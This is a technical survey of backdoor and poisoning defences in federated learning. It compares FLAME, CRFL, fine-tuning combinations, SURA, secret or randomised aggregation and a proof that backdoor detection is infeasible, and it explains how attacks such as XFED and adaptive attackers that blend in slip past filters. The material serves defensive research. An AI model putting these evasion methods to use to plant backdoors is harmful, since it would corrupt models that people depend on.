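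The clustering step corrects a weakness in older defences, which split clients into two groups and always discarded the smaller one. They discarded honest clients when there was no attack, and when attackers planted several backdoors at once, they could group some malicious clients with the honest ones.

Filtering and clipping updates greatly reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues tested this on a system that detects intrusions in the traffic of household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Noise alone eliminated the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which left main-task accuracy at 54.2%. With clustering to filter the updates, and with clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

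They also tested FLAME against constrain-and-scale, the 2018 attack that trains malicious updates to look normal. FLAME reduced the attack's success rate to zero on word prediction, CIFAR-10 and device traffic, and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of an unattacked model's. The median also stopped this attack on all three tasks, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.1%, compared with FLAME's 91.9%.

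FLAME also worked against other ways of inserting a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a distributed trigger from 93.8% to 3.2% and that of an edge-case attack from 42.8% to 4.0%. In the edge-case test, it lowered main-task accuracy by five percentage points.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues report success against 13 malware backdoors, 5 word backdoors and 90 image backdoors, but this evidence across triggers is less broad than it looks. Each image backdoor turned one whole class into another, and ten classes allow exactly 90 such pairs, so all 90 are variations on a single kind of attack.

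In one of FLAME's own adaptive tests, the attackers controlled 80 of 200 clients and arranged their models to blend in with the honest ones. About two-thirds of the clients the filter accepted were malicious, yet the backdoor had a success rate of zero. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues explain that blending in weakens a malicious update, so the noise can cancel what remains. If that were always true, an attacker could not both evade the filter and plant a working backdoor.

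FLAME uses differential privacy to prove that enough noise makes a model "backdoor-free". A training procedure is differentially private if changing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small chance of failure. If $\varepsilon$ is small, training with and without a poisoned record gives nearly the same results. The protection weakens as attackers poison more records. With $\varepsilon=1$ and five poisoned records, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. The proof covers only linear models, and its conclusion is partly true by definition, since "backdoor-free" there means sufficiently private. For neural networks, the evidence for FLAME is experimental.

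### CRFL: a certificate for each prediction

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger kind of evidence, a certificate for individual predictions. It guarantees that the prediction would have been the same if the attackers had not altered their training data. The guarantee covers any trigger pattern below a certain size.

During training, the server averages the updates as usual, scales down the model's parameters if necessary so that their norm is at most $\rho_t$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter. When training ends, it makes 1,000 copies of the model, adds fresh noise to each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions on each input.

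Noise makes the trained model a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Poisoned data would shift that distribution. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the clean and poisoned distributions overlap so much that a prediction made by a clear majority of models in one is also the majority prediction in the other. Each later round of honest training with fresh noise brings the two distributions closer together.

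Suppose that $f$ identical attackers strike together in one round. Let $v_1$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $v_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certificate then holds if the attackers changed each poisoned example by a distance of less than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,f\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{v_1}-\sqrt{v_2})^2\big)}{\prod_s\big(2\Phi(\rho_s/\sigma_s)-1\big)}} .$$

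Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, the product runs over the later rounds, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $L$ bounds how much a change in an example can alter the gradient. The strength of each attacker's influence, $a$, is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the share of its data that it poisons.

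Five attackers therefore reduce the certified trigger size to a fifth of what it is for one. Doubling the scaling factor halves it. A clearer vote increases it. For example, a split of 90% to 5% certifies a trigger about one and a half times as large as a split of 70% to 10%. A larger federation also increases the certified size by reducing each attacker's weight, unless the attackers scale up their updates in proportion.

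In theory, $r$ grows without limit as honest training continues, but in practice the extra rounds matter only if the noise is very large. If $\rho/\sigma$ is 5, a hundred further rounds change $r$ by less than 0.01%. If it is 2, they increase $r$ about tenfold, but for a one-layer MNIST classifier with 7,850 parameters, that ratio would mean adding a noise vector about 44 times as long as the model. Xie and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where more noise certified larger triggers but lowered accuracy.

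The certificate also requires a convex error function, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the experiments used only logistic regression on loan records, handwritten digits and handwritten characters. The attackers must train on altered data, scale the result, attack in a single round and behave honestly afterwards, so the proof does not cover a Byzantine client that sends an arbitrary vector. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to attacks repeated at fixed intervals.

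The certified sizes cover the trigger pattern but not the false label that usually goes with it, because the value of $L$ used in the experiments comes from comparing examples with different inputs but the same label. The general theorem allows for label changes, but covering them requires a different value of $L$.

To calculate $r$, the server also needs the number of attackers, their scaling factor and the share of data they poisoned, none of which it knows. It can only assume values and certify against attackers no stronger than those values imply. CRFL therefore covers a very wide range of trigger patterns but only a narrow range of ways to insert a backdoor.

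### Hammer and Anvil: large and small deviations

FLAME's design assumes that noise can remove any backdoor weak enough to pass its filter. Fenaux and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory in *Hammer and Anvil*, and found that FLAME itself did not always live up to it. Their theory describes an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

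$$\delta=\Big\|\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\Delta_i\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\frac1f\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\Delta_i\Big]\Big\| .$$

Outlier detection and robust aggregation, which Fenaux and colleagues call the anvil, work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out or exceed a limit. In removal, which they call the hammer, the server repairs the model after combining the updates. This works best when $\delta$ is small, because slight changes remove a weakly planted backdoor and leave the rest of the model intact.

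Suppose an outlier detector stops every backdoor with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and a removal method removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1=5$ and $\delta_2=3$, an attacker facing both must keep $\delta$ between 3 and 5. If the removal method worked up to 6, the two defences together would stop every backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences has $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$.

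They remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the global model, which means training it further on clean data held by the server. They adapted an existing technique that varies the learning rate sharply. In federated learning the high rates often destroyed the model, so they limited the size of each gradient. The server fine-tunes for 100 passes over its data and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs. In their tests this was also the most accurate version with an attack success rate below 50%, so the server did not need to know the trigger to choose it.

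#### Single defences against a fully informed attacker

To test the theory, Fenaux and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker than FLAME's designers had tested, one that knows the defence and all its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. They borrowed this approach from cryptography, where systems are designed to survive a very powerful adversary so that they will also withstand weaker ones. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 8 of them malicious, and counted a defence as beaten if the backdoor worked at least half the time.

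Fine-tuning alone, Krum and norm clipping each failed with one malicious client. The attack success rate was 97% against Krum and 90% against norm clipping. FLAME failed with two malicious clients, at an attack success rate of 56%, which rose to 98% with eight. Multi-Metrics, which scores clients by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%, was the most resistant single defence, but it failed with four malicious clients.

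These defences fail because they must be mild enough to keep the model useful, which leaves room for an attack. An outlier detector has to accept the normal variation among honest updates, so it also accepts malicious updates that stay within that range. A clipping limit loose enough for honest clients to train the model also lets an attacker influence it. Fine-tuning gentle enough to preserve the model's accuracy can leave a strongly planted backdoor in place. FLAME combines several mechanisms, but Fenaux and colleagues argue that it is still exposed to small deviations by several clients at once. This contradicts FLAME's own test, in which attacks that blended in were always too weak to succeed. Those attackers did not use the honest updates to work out how far they could deviate undetected.

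The attackers sometimes needed more clients to defeat FLAME. With uneven CIFAR-10 data they needed four, and on MNIST they needed eight, possibly because a small network trained on a simple task has less room for a hidden backdoor.

Fenaux and colleagues claim to break 13 defences, but they ran only seven of the attacks they designed. They predicted, plausibly, that the other six attacks would succeed because the defences they targeted either resembled ones already beaten or contained a component already beaten.

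#### Combined defences

They then added fine-tuning to six of the defences. The table gives the number of malicious clients needed to beat each one on CIFAR-10. The last two columns describe the combined defence at that number, or under the strongest attack if it was never beaten.

| Defence | Clients needed, alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
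| FLAME | 2 | not beaten with 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | not beaten with 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not beaten with 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

Median of means divides the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The repeated version does this ten times and averages the results.

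The three successful combinations clearly improve on their parts. Krum alone let a single attacker succeed nearly every time, but Krum with fine-tuning held eight attackers to about one success in four. The three were also unbeaten with uneven data, where attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 37.9%, and on MNIST, where they ranged from 11.7% to 37.1%.

"Not beaten" is a generous description, though, because an attacker who can try three times will probably succeed if the backdoor works on 35.5% of triggered inputs. When Fenaux and colleagues ran four standard attacks against the same combinations, most success rates were between 3% and 4%, which is probably close to what a clean model would show. Even FLAME's 13.7% therefore suggests that some of the backdoor survived. Each figure is also an average of three runs, so the 35.5% could include one run in which the backdoor worked nearly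 every time.

The combinations also reduced main-task accuracy, which was 84.6% with eight attackers and no defence. The three successful combinations lowered it by between 5 and 10 percentage points, and FLAME with fine-tuning, which stopped the most attacks, lowered it the most. With uneven data, their accuracy was between 70% and 74%. On MNIST, an easier task, it was about 98%.

Fine-tuning also needs clean, labelled data at the server. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set. The average client held slightly more, so they describe the server as equivalent to one trusted client. Using more data helped only marginally. A consortium of hospitals might be able to supply such a dataset by trusting one member.

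#### How far the theory goes

The paper's propositions are informal arguments, and at least one corollary is too strong. According to that corollary, every outlier detector or robust aggregation rule removes the backdoor once $\delta$ is large enough. Norm clipping is a counterexample because it shortens a distant update but keeps its direction, and in the paper's experiment one malicious client at the limit was enough to plant a backdoor. Krum may be another counterexample, since it did not stop the scaled attack in Dao and colleagues' tests.

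A single distance cannot capture everything a defence responds to. FLAME's clustering depends on angles, and two updates at the same distance from the honest average can have very different effects on the model. Fenaux and colleagues also do not measure $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$ for any defence. The theory explains why it makes sense to combine two kinds of defence, but it did not predict that fine-tuning would rescue Krum but not median of means.

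The evidence for the conjecture is a set of failed attacks. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on an outlier detector is also the best attack on that detector combined with fine-tuning, so they reused the attacks they had designed for the individual defences. This assumes that the original attacks were optimal, but they were found by approximate searches. An attack optimised against both stages at once would be a harder test.

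The experiments also covered only image classification, on two datasets. They included standard attacks but not IBA, A3FL or edge-case inputs, which have caused trouble for other defences. Edge-case inputs would be a particularly useful test of fine-tuning, because they are rare and a small clean dataset may contain nothing like them.

### Newer general defences

Several recent defences look for a property that their designers expect most or all backdoors to share. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers of the network. In each round, the server finds the layers where clients' updates differ most in direction and clusters clients using only those layers. A second check looks for malicious clients that the clustering accepted and honest ones that it rejected. For each client judged malicious after both steps,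 FedSurrogate replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and gives the resulting update less weight.

FedSurrogate flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients as malicious, while the nearest defence of comparable effectiveness flagged 31% to 32%. This difference matters for honest clients with unusual data. Attack success rates stayed below 2.1% on four benchmarks, and accuracy was within three points of plain averaging. The tests covered only three families of attack: an ordinary trigger, a distributed trigger and Neurotoxin. The method also assumes that most clients are honest.

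Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, reason that a backdoor has to keep working as the model changes from round to round, so malicious clients' models should respond to inputs with unusually little variation. Their defence, FeRA, measures this variation inside the network using 64 examples held by the server. It flags clients that combine low variation with other signs of coordination, and separately flags clients whose updates are too large. Across six datasets and nine attacks, the attacks' average success rate with uneven data was about 1.67%. This is broader evidence than FedSurrogate's, but Obioma and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see other clients' models, so they did not test FeRA against the fully informed attacker that defeated FLAME.

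Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, probe each client's model by making it forget. Their defence, SURA, needs only ten clean, labelled images. For each client, the server

1. builds a test model mostly from that client's update, with a little of the average update mixed in;
2. trains it for 12 steps to do worse on the ten images;
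3. measures how much its error on them has risen;
4. rejects the client if the rise is far above the median for all clients.

Backdoored models tend to forget faster, apparently because some of their parameters serve the backdoor and do little for ordinary images. Many image classifiers keep running averages of their internal signals, and the forgetting steps disturb these averages, so SURA restores the original values before measuring the error. In a comparison at the same false-alarm rate, restoring them cut the mean attack success rate from 29% to 0.83%. Because of this step, the method currently applies only to networks that keep such averages.

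Kim and colleagues tested SURA on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, with very uneven data and 4 of 20 clients malicious. The mean success rate of six attacks was 0.53%, compared with 99.3% under plain averaging and 0.29% when the server knew which clients to exclude. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. MASA, an earlier forgetting-based method, did about as well with 500 images, but with ten, the attacks' mean success rate was 80%.

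The server sets SURA's threshold using only runs without attackers, so the defender needs to know the task but not the attack. When Kim and colleagues moved SURA to CIFAR-10 and a different network without adjusting any settings, the attacks' mean success rate rose to 26%, which was still lower than MASA's 49% with 500 images.

In Kim and colleagues' adaptive tests, attackers who knew the defence but not the ten images succeeded less than 1% of the time. Once the images were disclosed, an attacker who adjusted both the direction and the size of its updates succeeded 94.9% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues had predicted that attackers could substitute their own clean data for the server's. They designed an attack on MASA based on this idea but did not run it.

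Relying on ten secret images is not necessarily a fatal weakness, since cryptography also relies on secret keys, which are useful partly because their owners can replace them. Kim and colleagues kept the same ten images throughout training, but three other random sets worked about as well with the same threshold, so a server with a modest supply of clean images could probably change them regularly.

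## The argument that the defender must choose before knowing the attack

Benchmarks show which defence works best against a given attack, but the operator of a real server does not know which attack to prepare for. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, define an attack type as three things taken together:

- the objective, which is either untargeted or targeted (a backdoor, for instance);
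- the method, which is the algorithm that produces the malicious updates;
- the configuration, which covers the method's settings, the trigger, the target label and what the attacker knows about the system.

Yue and colleagues describe one attacker that uses a distributed trigger to plant a backdoor, cutting the trigger into four pieces and poisoning half of each malicious client's data. Each malicious client has its own type, so the server may face several types at once. They also describe rounds in which one group of attackers plants a backdoor while another tries to wreck the model, or in which some attackers send decoys to draw attention away from the rest.

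There may also be no attack, and then a defence only does harm. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FLPoison, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy, Krum 73.5% and the median 62.1%.

### The argument

The case for saying that the defender has to choose blind rests on four premises:

1. The defence must be running before malicious updates arrive.
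2. The attacker can learn or infer the defence and adapt to it.
3. What the server sees does not reveal the attack type.
4. No available defence is best against every type.

Bouchiha and colleagues build much of this into their benchmark. Their attackers know the aggregation rule and its settings, while the defender does not know the attack strategy, which clients are malicious, or how many there are.

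The argument depends most on two premises, that the updates do not reveal the attack type and that no single defence is best against every attack. A server that could identify the attack type from the updates could wait and then pick the right defence. If one defence were best against everything, the operator could use it without knowing the attack type. Timing and adaptation make the defender's position worse, but even a defender who acted late against an attacker who never adapted would have to choose without knowing the attack if the updates revealed nothing.

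### Changing the defence later

A server can change its aggregation rule during training. Yue and colleagues propose a server that holds 100 reference examples, runs several aggregation rules in every round and keeps whichever result has the lowest error on those examples. An operator can also repair the model after training or go back to an earlier saved version.

Whether this is soon enough depends on what the attack does in the meantime. An untargeted attack mostly wastes training time, provided the operator notices it, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a backdoor can work almost perfectly after one round. Li and colleagues judge a defence by how well it protects the model in every round, because clients may leave at any time and take the current model with them. In the production systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the model that a device uses is separate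 from the model that it helps to train, which suggests that a backdoor does little harm until the operator releases the new model. The first premise is too strong for such a system, because the operator needs an adequate defence by the release date, not necessarily by the first malicious update.

The operator also needs a reason to change the defence. A large fall in accuracy would be one, but Shejwalkar and colleagues note that small falls are hard to detect because nobody knows what accuracy the model should have achieved. A provider whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it barely affects ordinary accuracy. Choosing rules by their error on ordinary examples has the same weakness, although Yue and colleagues found that their method resisted backdoors in most of their tests.

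An operator who repairs every model before release doesn't have to wait for a warning, but must choose a repair method without knowing what needs repairing. Li and colleagues tested two methods: NeuroClip, which limits the strength of neurons' signals, and pruning, which removes suspicious neurons. Both were vulnerable to a backdoor attacker that had trained against them in advance using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Similarly, a server that switches rules every round still chooses from a fixed list using a fixed test.

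### Keeping the defence secret

A defender can try to stop attackers from adapting to the defence by keeping it secret. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied how much this helps in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*. They concede that attackers can eventually identify a fixed secret rule by trying several attacks and seeing which does the most damage. Attackers can observe the results because the server has to send the global model back to its clients. Some attacks already use such feedback. 3DFed, a backdoor attack described by Yue and colleagues, adjusts its settings during training based on how its earlier updates fared.

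Zhao and colleagues therefore have the server draw a rule at random in each round from a secret list. Suppose the list contains rules A and B, and the attackers have one attack designed for each. The figures are invented and give the harm from each attack in points of accuracy:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Attack on B | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If the server always uses a known rule, the attackers can do at least 8 points of harm. If it tosses a coin each round to choose its rule and the attackers know the list, their best choice is the attack on A, which does 6 points of harm on average. If they do not know the list and pick an attack at random, the average is 5.5. This is what Zhao and colleagues mean when they say that a black-box server reduces the harm from a maximum to an expectation.

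Most of the gain in this example comes from the coin toss, and little from hiding the list. This matters because of Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shejwalkar and colleagues follow it by assuming that the attacker knows the server's limit on the length of updates. A fresh coin toss is like a key because knowing the system does not help anyone predict it. The list is part of the system, so an operator should expect it to leak. In a consortium of hospitals, the members would probably have agreed on the list themselves.

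Randomisation can stall training if some rules on the list fail badly. Zhao and colleagues prove that training still moves in the right direction on average if the rules that withstand the attack are likely enough to be chosen. Suppose each rule that withstands the attack moves the model one unit in the right direction, and each rule that fails moves it three units in the wrong direction. Training then progresses on average only if the probability of choosing a rule that withstands the attack is more than three-quarters. With four equally likely rules, a single failing rule would be enough to stop progress.

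In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the server chose among Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and between 2.5% and 10% of clients were malicious. Against attacks designed for particular rules, drawing a rule from a secret list preserved more accuracy than using a known rule or drawing from a known list. But they tested only untargeted attacks, and an average is a poor measure of safety against backdoors. Suppose one rule in four lets a backdoor through and one successful round is enough to plant it. An attacker who takes part in ten rounds then has a 94% chance of planting it.

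Secrecy also helps only if the attacker needs the secret. The attack that Mouri and colleagues call XFED was designed to work without it. Each malicious client knows its own data, its own training code and the global models it has received. It does not know the aggregation rule, see other clients' updates or communicate with other attackers. In each round it

1. trains honestly to obtain an ordinary update;
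2. measures how much the global model has typically changed from round to round;
3. uses that to estimate how far apart honest updates are likely to be;
4. shifts its own update by about that distance in the direction opposite to the honest one.

The attackers exploit the normal differences between honest clients, which any usable defence has to tolerate, without trying to work out what the defence is.

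Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with the Fang attack, which uses knowledge of the aggregation rule to tailor its updates. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Losses are in percentage points. The researchers ran the Fang attack against only some of the defences.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Loss under Fang, rule known | Loss under XFED, rule unknown |
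|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 82.4 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 84.3 | not tested | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | not tested | 8.8 |

Knowing the rule helped the attacker against the median but made almost no difference against the trimmed mean. Against Multi-Krum, XFED did more damage than the better-informed attack. FLTrust, which relies on clean data at the server, was the only defence in the table to keep the loss below ten points.

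Mouri and colleagues, however, assume that every client receives the global model in every round. If a system sent it only to the clients selected for that round, an infected phone would rarely see two successive versions and would find it harder to estimate the distance. The researchers also tested only untargeted attacks, mostly on clients with similar data. Still, an operator cannot rely on keeping the defence secret to stop such an attack, because the attacker does not need to know the defence.

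### Reading the attack from what the server sees

Secure aggregation can leave the server with almost nothing to read. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 1.0, 1.1 and 100. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 5, and B and C share 20. The clients then send:

- A: 1.0 + 7 + 5 = 13.0
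- B: 1.1 − 7 + 20 = 14.1
- C: 100 − 5 − 20 = 75.0

The total is 102.1, the same as for the real updates, because every random number cancels. Real protocols use numbers so large that each message looks like noise. The server can compute the total but cannot tell that C's update was 100, so it cannot run Krum, the median or FLTrust in their usual form. It can still add noise to the combined model or fine-tune it, and clients can use cryptographic proofs to show that their updates are within a length limit without revealing them. An operator who adopts secure aggregation to protect clients' privacy therefore loses many defences and most of the evidence about which one is needed.

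Without secure aggregation, the server can see that an update is unusual, but not why. It may come from an untargeted attacker, a client planting a backdoor, or an honest client with unusual data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add that honest updates may be scattered because clients' data differ, while coordinated malicious updates form a tight group that a clustering defence wrongly classifies as the honest majority.

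Identifying a backdoor is harder still, because the server never receives an input with the trigger. It could try to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then remove the backdoor, which Li and colleagues call "infer-then-counter". One of their two main objections is that the defender must already suspect a backdoor to look for a trigger. The other is that the search usually takes place offline, so it cannot respond to an attacker who adapts during training. They found that attempts to infer attacks during training covered only a few types.

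In their own method, the server simulates federated training on generated data, under a range of attacks, before real training starts. From these simulations it learns a policy for adjusting several defences in every round, which it then updates during real training using what it observes. This updating takes 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, so the attacker can be active for a tenth of training before the adaptation is complete.

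Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with parts of the attack type hidden from the server. When the server had the trigger but not the target label, protection was unstable because the policy sometimes defended against the wrong label. When it had the label but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. When the server also tried to reconstruct the trigger and clients' data during training, the backdoor's effect fell by nearly 70%.

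That is real progress, but the trigger was one fixed pattern, which is the easiest kind to reconstruct. The server also needs to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. It then recovers clients' data from those updates, which many people adopt federated learning to avoid. Li and colleagues blur the recovered data to protect privacy, but clients might reasonably object to the server recovering it at all.

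### Attackers who change their behaviour

Even a correct inference may not stay correct. In the attacks that Zhang, Yang and colleagues study, each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to attack or behave honestly, and it can use the honest rounds to build trust. If a server scores clients by the share of their past updates that looked normal, a client that behaves well for 99 rounds will still have a perfect score when it plants a backdoor in the hundredth.

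Several defences, including FoolsGold and momentum-based rules, use clients' past behaviour. Past rounds don't reliably predict the number of attackers in the next round. If six clients are malicious and each independently attacks half the time, the server will receive three malicious updates in an average round but four or more in about a third of rounds.

The EnCAgg defence judges updates afresh in each round by comparing them with those of a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It accepts updates that lie close to these known honest updates or that it can link to them through a chain of nearby points. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10% of updates malicious under the A Little Is Enough attack, EnCAgg reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for FLTrust and 36.2% for the trimmed mean. Both of those defences had exceeded 80% without an attack. With up to 60% of updates malicious, EnCAgg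 still reached 80.7%, while FLTrust fell to 20.2%.

These results show that EnCAgg can cope with intermittent attackers, but not how much harm the intermittency itself causes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report no comparison with clients that attack in every round, so the other defences may have failed simply because the attack was strong. Knowing that certain clients are honest is also a considerable advantage that many operators lack.

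Attackers can vary their method as well as their timing. Yue and colleagues tested FreqFed, a defence that clusters updates by their low-frequency components. It withstood the Neurotoxin backdoor and inner product manipulation separately, but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. Mixing attacks does not always help the attacker, since Balance, a defence that compares updates with a reference, did better against two mixtures than against Neurotoxin alone. An operator therefore cannot predict how a defence will perform against a combination of attacks from its scores against each attack alone.

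### No defence that wins everywhere

In FLPoison and BackFed, the best defence depended on the attack, the dataset and how clients' data differed. Results from Li and colleagues show that combining defences does not necessarily solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust with NeuroClip limited a single-trigger backdoor to a 10.6% success rate, about the rate without an attack. With a distributed trigger, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time against the same combination and 80.5% against FLTrust alone.

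Combining clipping with the median gave more consistent results but was not very useful. The two backdoors still succeeded 53% and 63% of the time, and accuracy without an attack was only 52.8%, compared with 70.8% for plain averaging. Li and colleagues had tuned both combinations using the measured success of the backdoor, which a real operator could not do. Their adaptive method lowered the backdoor success rates to 1.4% and 28.4%, but it had been trained against both attacks beforehand.

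This evidence covers only the defences tested so far, so it cannot rule out a future defence that beats all the others. The premise also sets a higher standard than an operator needs. A defence that was good enough against every likely attack would be enough, even if each attack had some other defence that handled it slightly better.

### Do real attackers control enough clients?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such a defence already exists for untargeted attacks on large systems. They estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or take over the training software of at most 0.01%. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which alone would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade security checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app.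 They suggest that someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could control a tenth of clients could probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server.

Their experiments mostly support this view. With 1% of clients malicious, robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings, and norm clipping did as well as rules that need more computation. In a test lasting 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and clipping lost less than five points. The figures for plain averaging are less clear, because the paper's introduction gives the ten-point FEMNIST loss from model poisoning, while its results section reports about two points. Even the larger loss is a reason to add a defence that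 needs little computation rather than an elaborate one.

Mouri and colleagues answer part of the objection. Coordinating thousands of phones in secret is difficult, but XFED does not require it, because malware could infect the phones and then act on each one independently. The attacker still has to infect enough phones, and the main experiments assumed that 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean 200,000 phones in a system with a million users. When Mouri and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 30%, larger shares did more damage. They have made the attack easier to run, but they have not shown that it works at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

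Other researchers have proposed attacks that use fake clients, which an attacker can run cheaply on emulators instead of buying or infecting phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep fake clients out. If that assumption is wrong, their cost estimate is too high, and the operator should probably fix client verification before working on aggregation rules.

The objection is weaker for backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test. The word-prediction backdoor by Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked half the time against plain averaging with 0.01% of clients malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible. Clipping later proved unreliable against such backdoors.

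The case against worrying about poisoning is also weaker for small federations, since one malicious hospital in a group of ten is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and that untargeted data poisoning had no effect in their tests of this setting, even against plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there because they considered a break-in too unlikely. For a hospital group, the case therefore depends on how far the members trust one another's staff and security, and an aggregation rule is supposed to help when that trust is misplaced.

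## Whether any defence can do without assumptions about the attack

Experiments cannot settle whether any defence could work against every backdoor, because researchers can only test attacks that someone has thought of. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which presents a way to check whether model providers are honest, lists as a limitation that the possible backdoors and adaptive attacks are open-ended. A proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, and Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, under fairly general conditions, no detector works against every backdoor.

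### The detector's task

Their setting is a single model trained on one dataset of $N$ examples, each of which may include a label. Clean examples are independent draws from a distribution $P_0$. With probability one half, an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ of them with draws from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector has to work out whether this happened. Its error $\alpha$ is the probability that it is wrong, so guessing has an error of one half.

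Pichler and colleagues consider four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

1. the trained model and some extra clean examples;
2. the training data and some extra clean examples;
3. the training data and complete knowledge of $P_0$;
4. the training data and complete knowledge of both $P_0$ and $P_b$.

The first is in the position of someone checking a finished model. Extra information cannot make detection harder, so if a detector fails with the training data and complete knowledge of $P_0$, someone who has only the model and a few clean examples must fail too.

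If $P_b$ were the same as $P_0$, there would be nothing to detect, so the theorem requires the two to differ by a minimum amount. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)=\sup_A\,|P_0(A)-P_b(A)| .$$

Suppose a yellow square appears in one in 1,000 clean pictures and in every backdoored picture. The two probabilities differ by 0.999, so the distance between the clean and backdoored distributions is at least 0.999. Pichler and colleagues require a distance of at least $1-\beta$ and use $\beta=0.001$ in their calculations, so this example meets their requirement. Anyone who knows what to look for can easily find a backdoor that different from clean data.

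### The theorem

Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of different data points that could possibly occur. If it is infinite and $\beta$ is above zero, every detector that does not know $P_b$ has a worst-case error of one half, the same as a coin toss. If it is finite, a detector can keep its error to $\alpha$ in every case only if

$$N\ge\sqrt{\ell\,(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)+\tfrac14\ell^2}\;-\;\tfrac12\ell .$$

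Here $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of $1/(2\alpha)$, which is zero for a detector no better than a coin toss and grows as the permitted error shrinks. The bound grows roughly with the square root of $\beta|\mathcal X|$. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are $|\mathcal X|=256^{3072}$ possible pictures. With $\alpha=0.1$, the detector would need at least $10^{3697}$ training examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For MNIST the figure is $10^{942}$. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the formula gives about 60, which Pichler and colleagues round down to a power of ten, giving 10.

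The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that all possible data points are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a fraction $\beta$ of the points at random and draws all its poisoned examples from that set. The set has probability 1 under $P_b$ and at most $\beta$ under $P_0$, so the two distributions are far enough apart. But the detector is not given this set, so the poisoned examples look like ordinary draws from $P_0$ until one of them appears twice. Repeats only become likely when $N$ approaches the square root of the size of the set, just as 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

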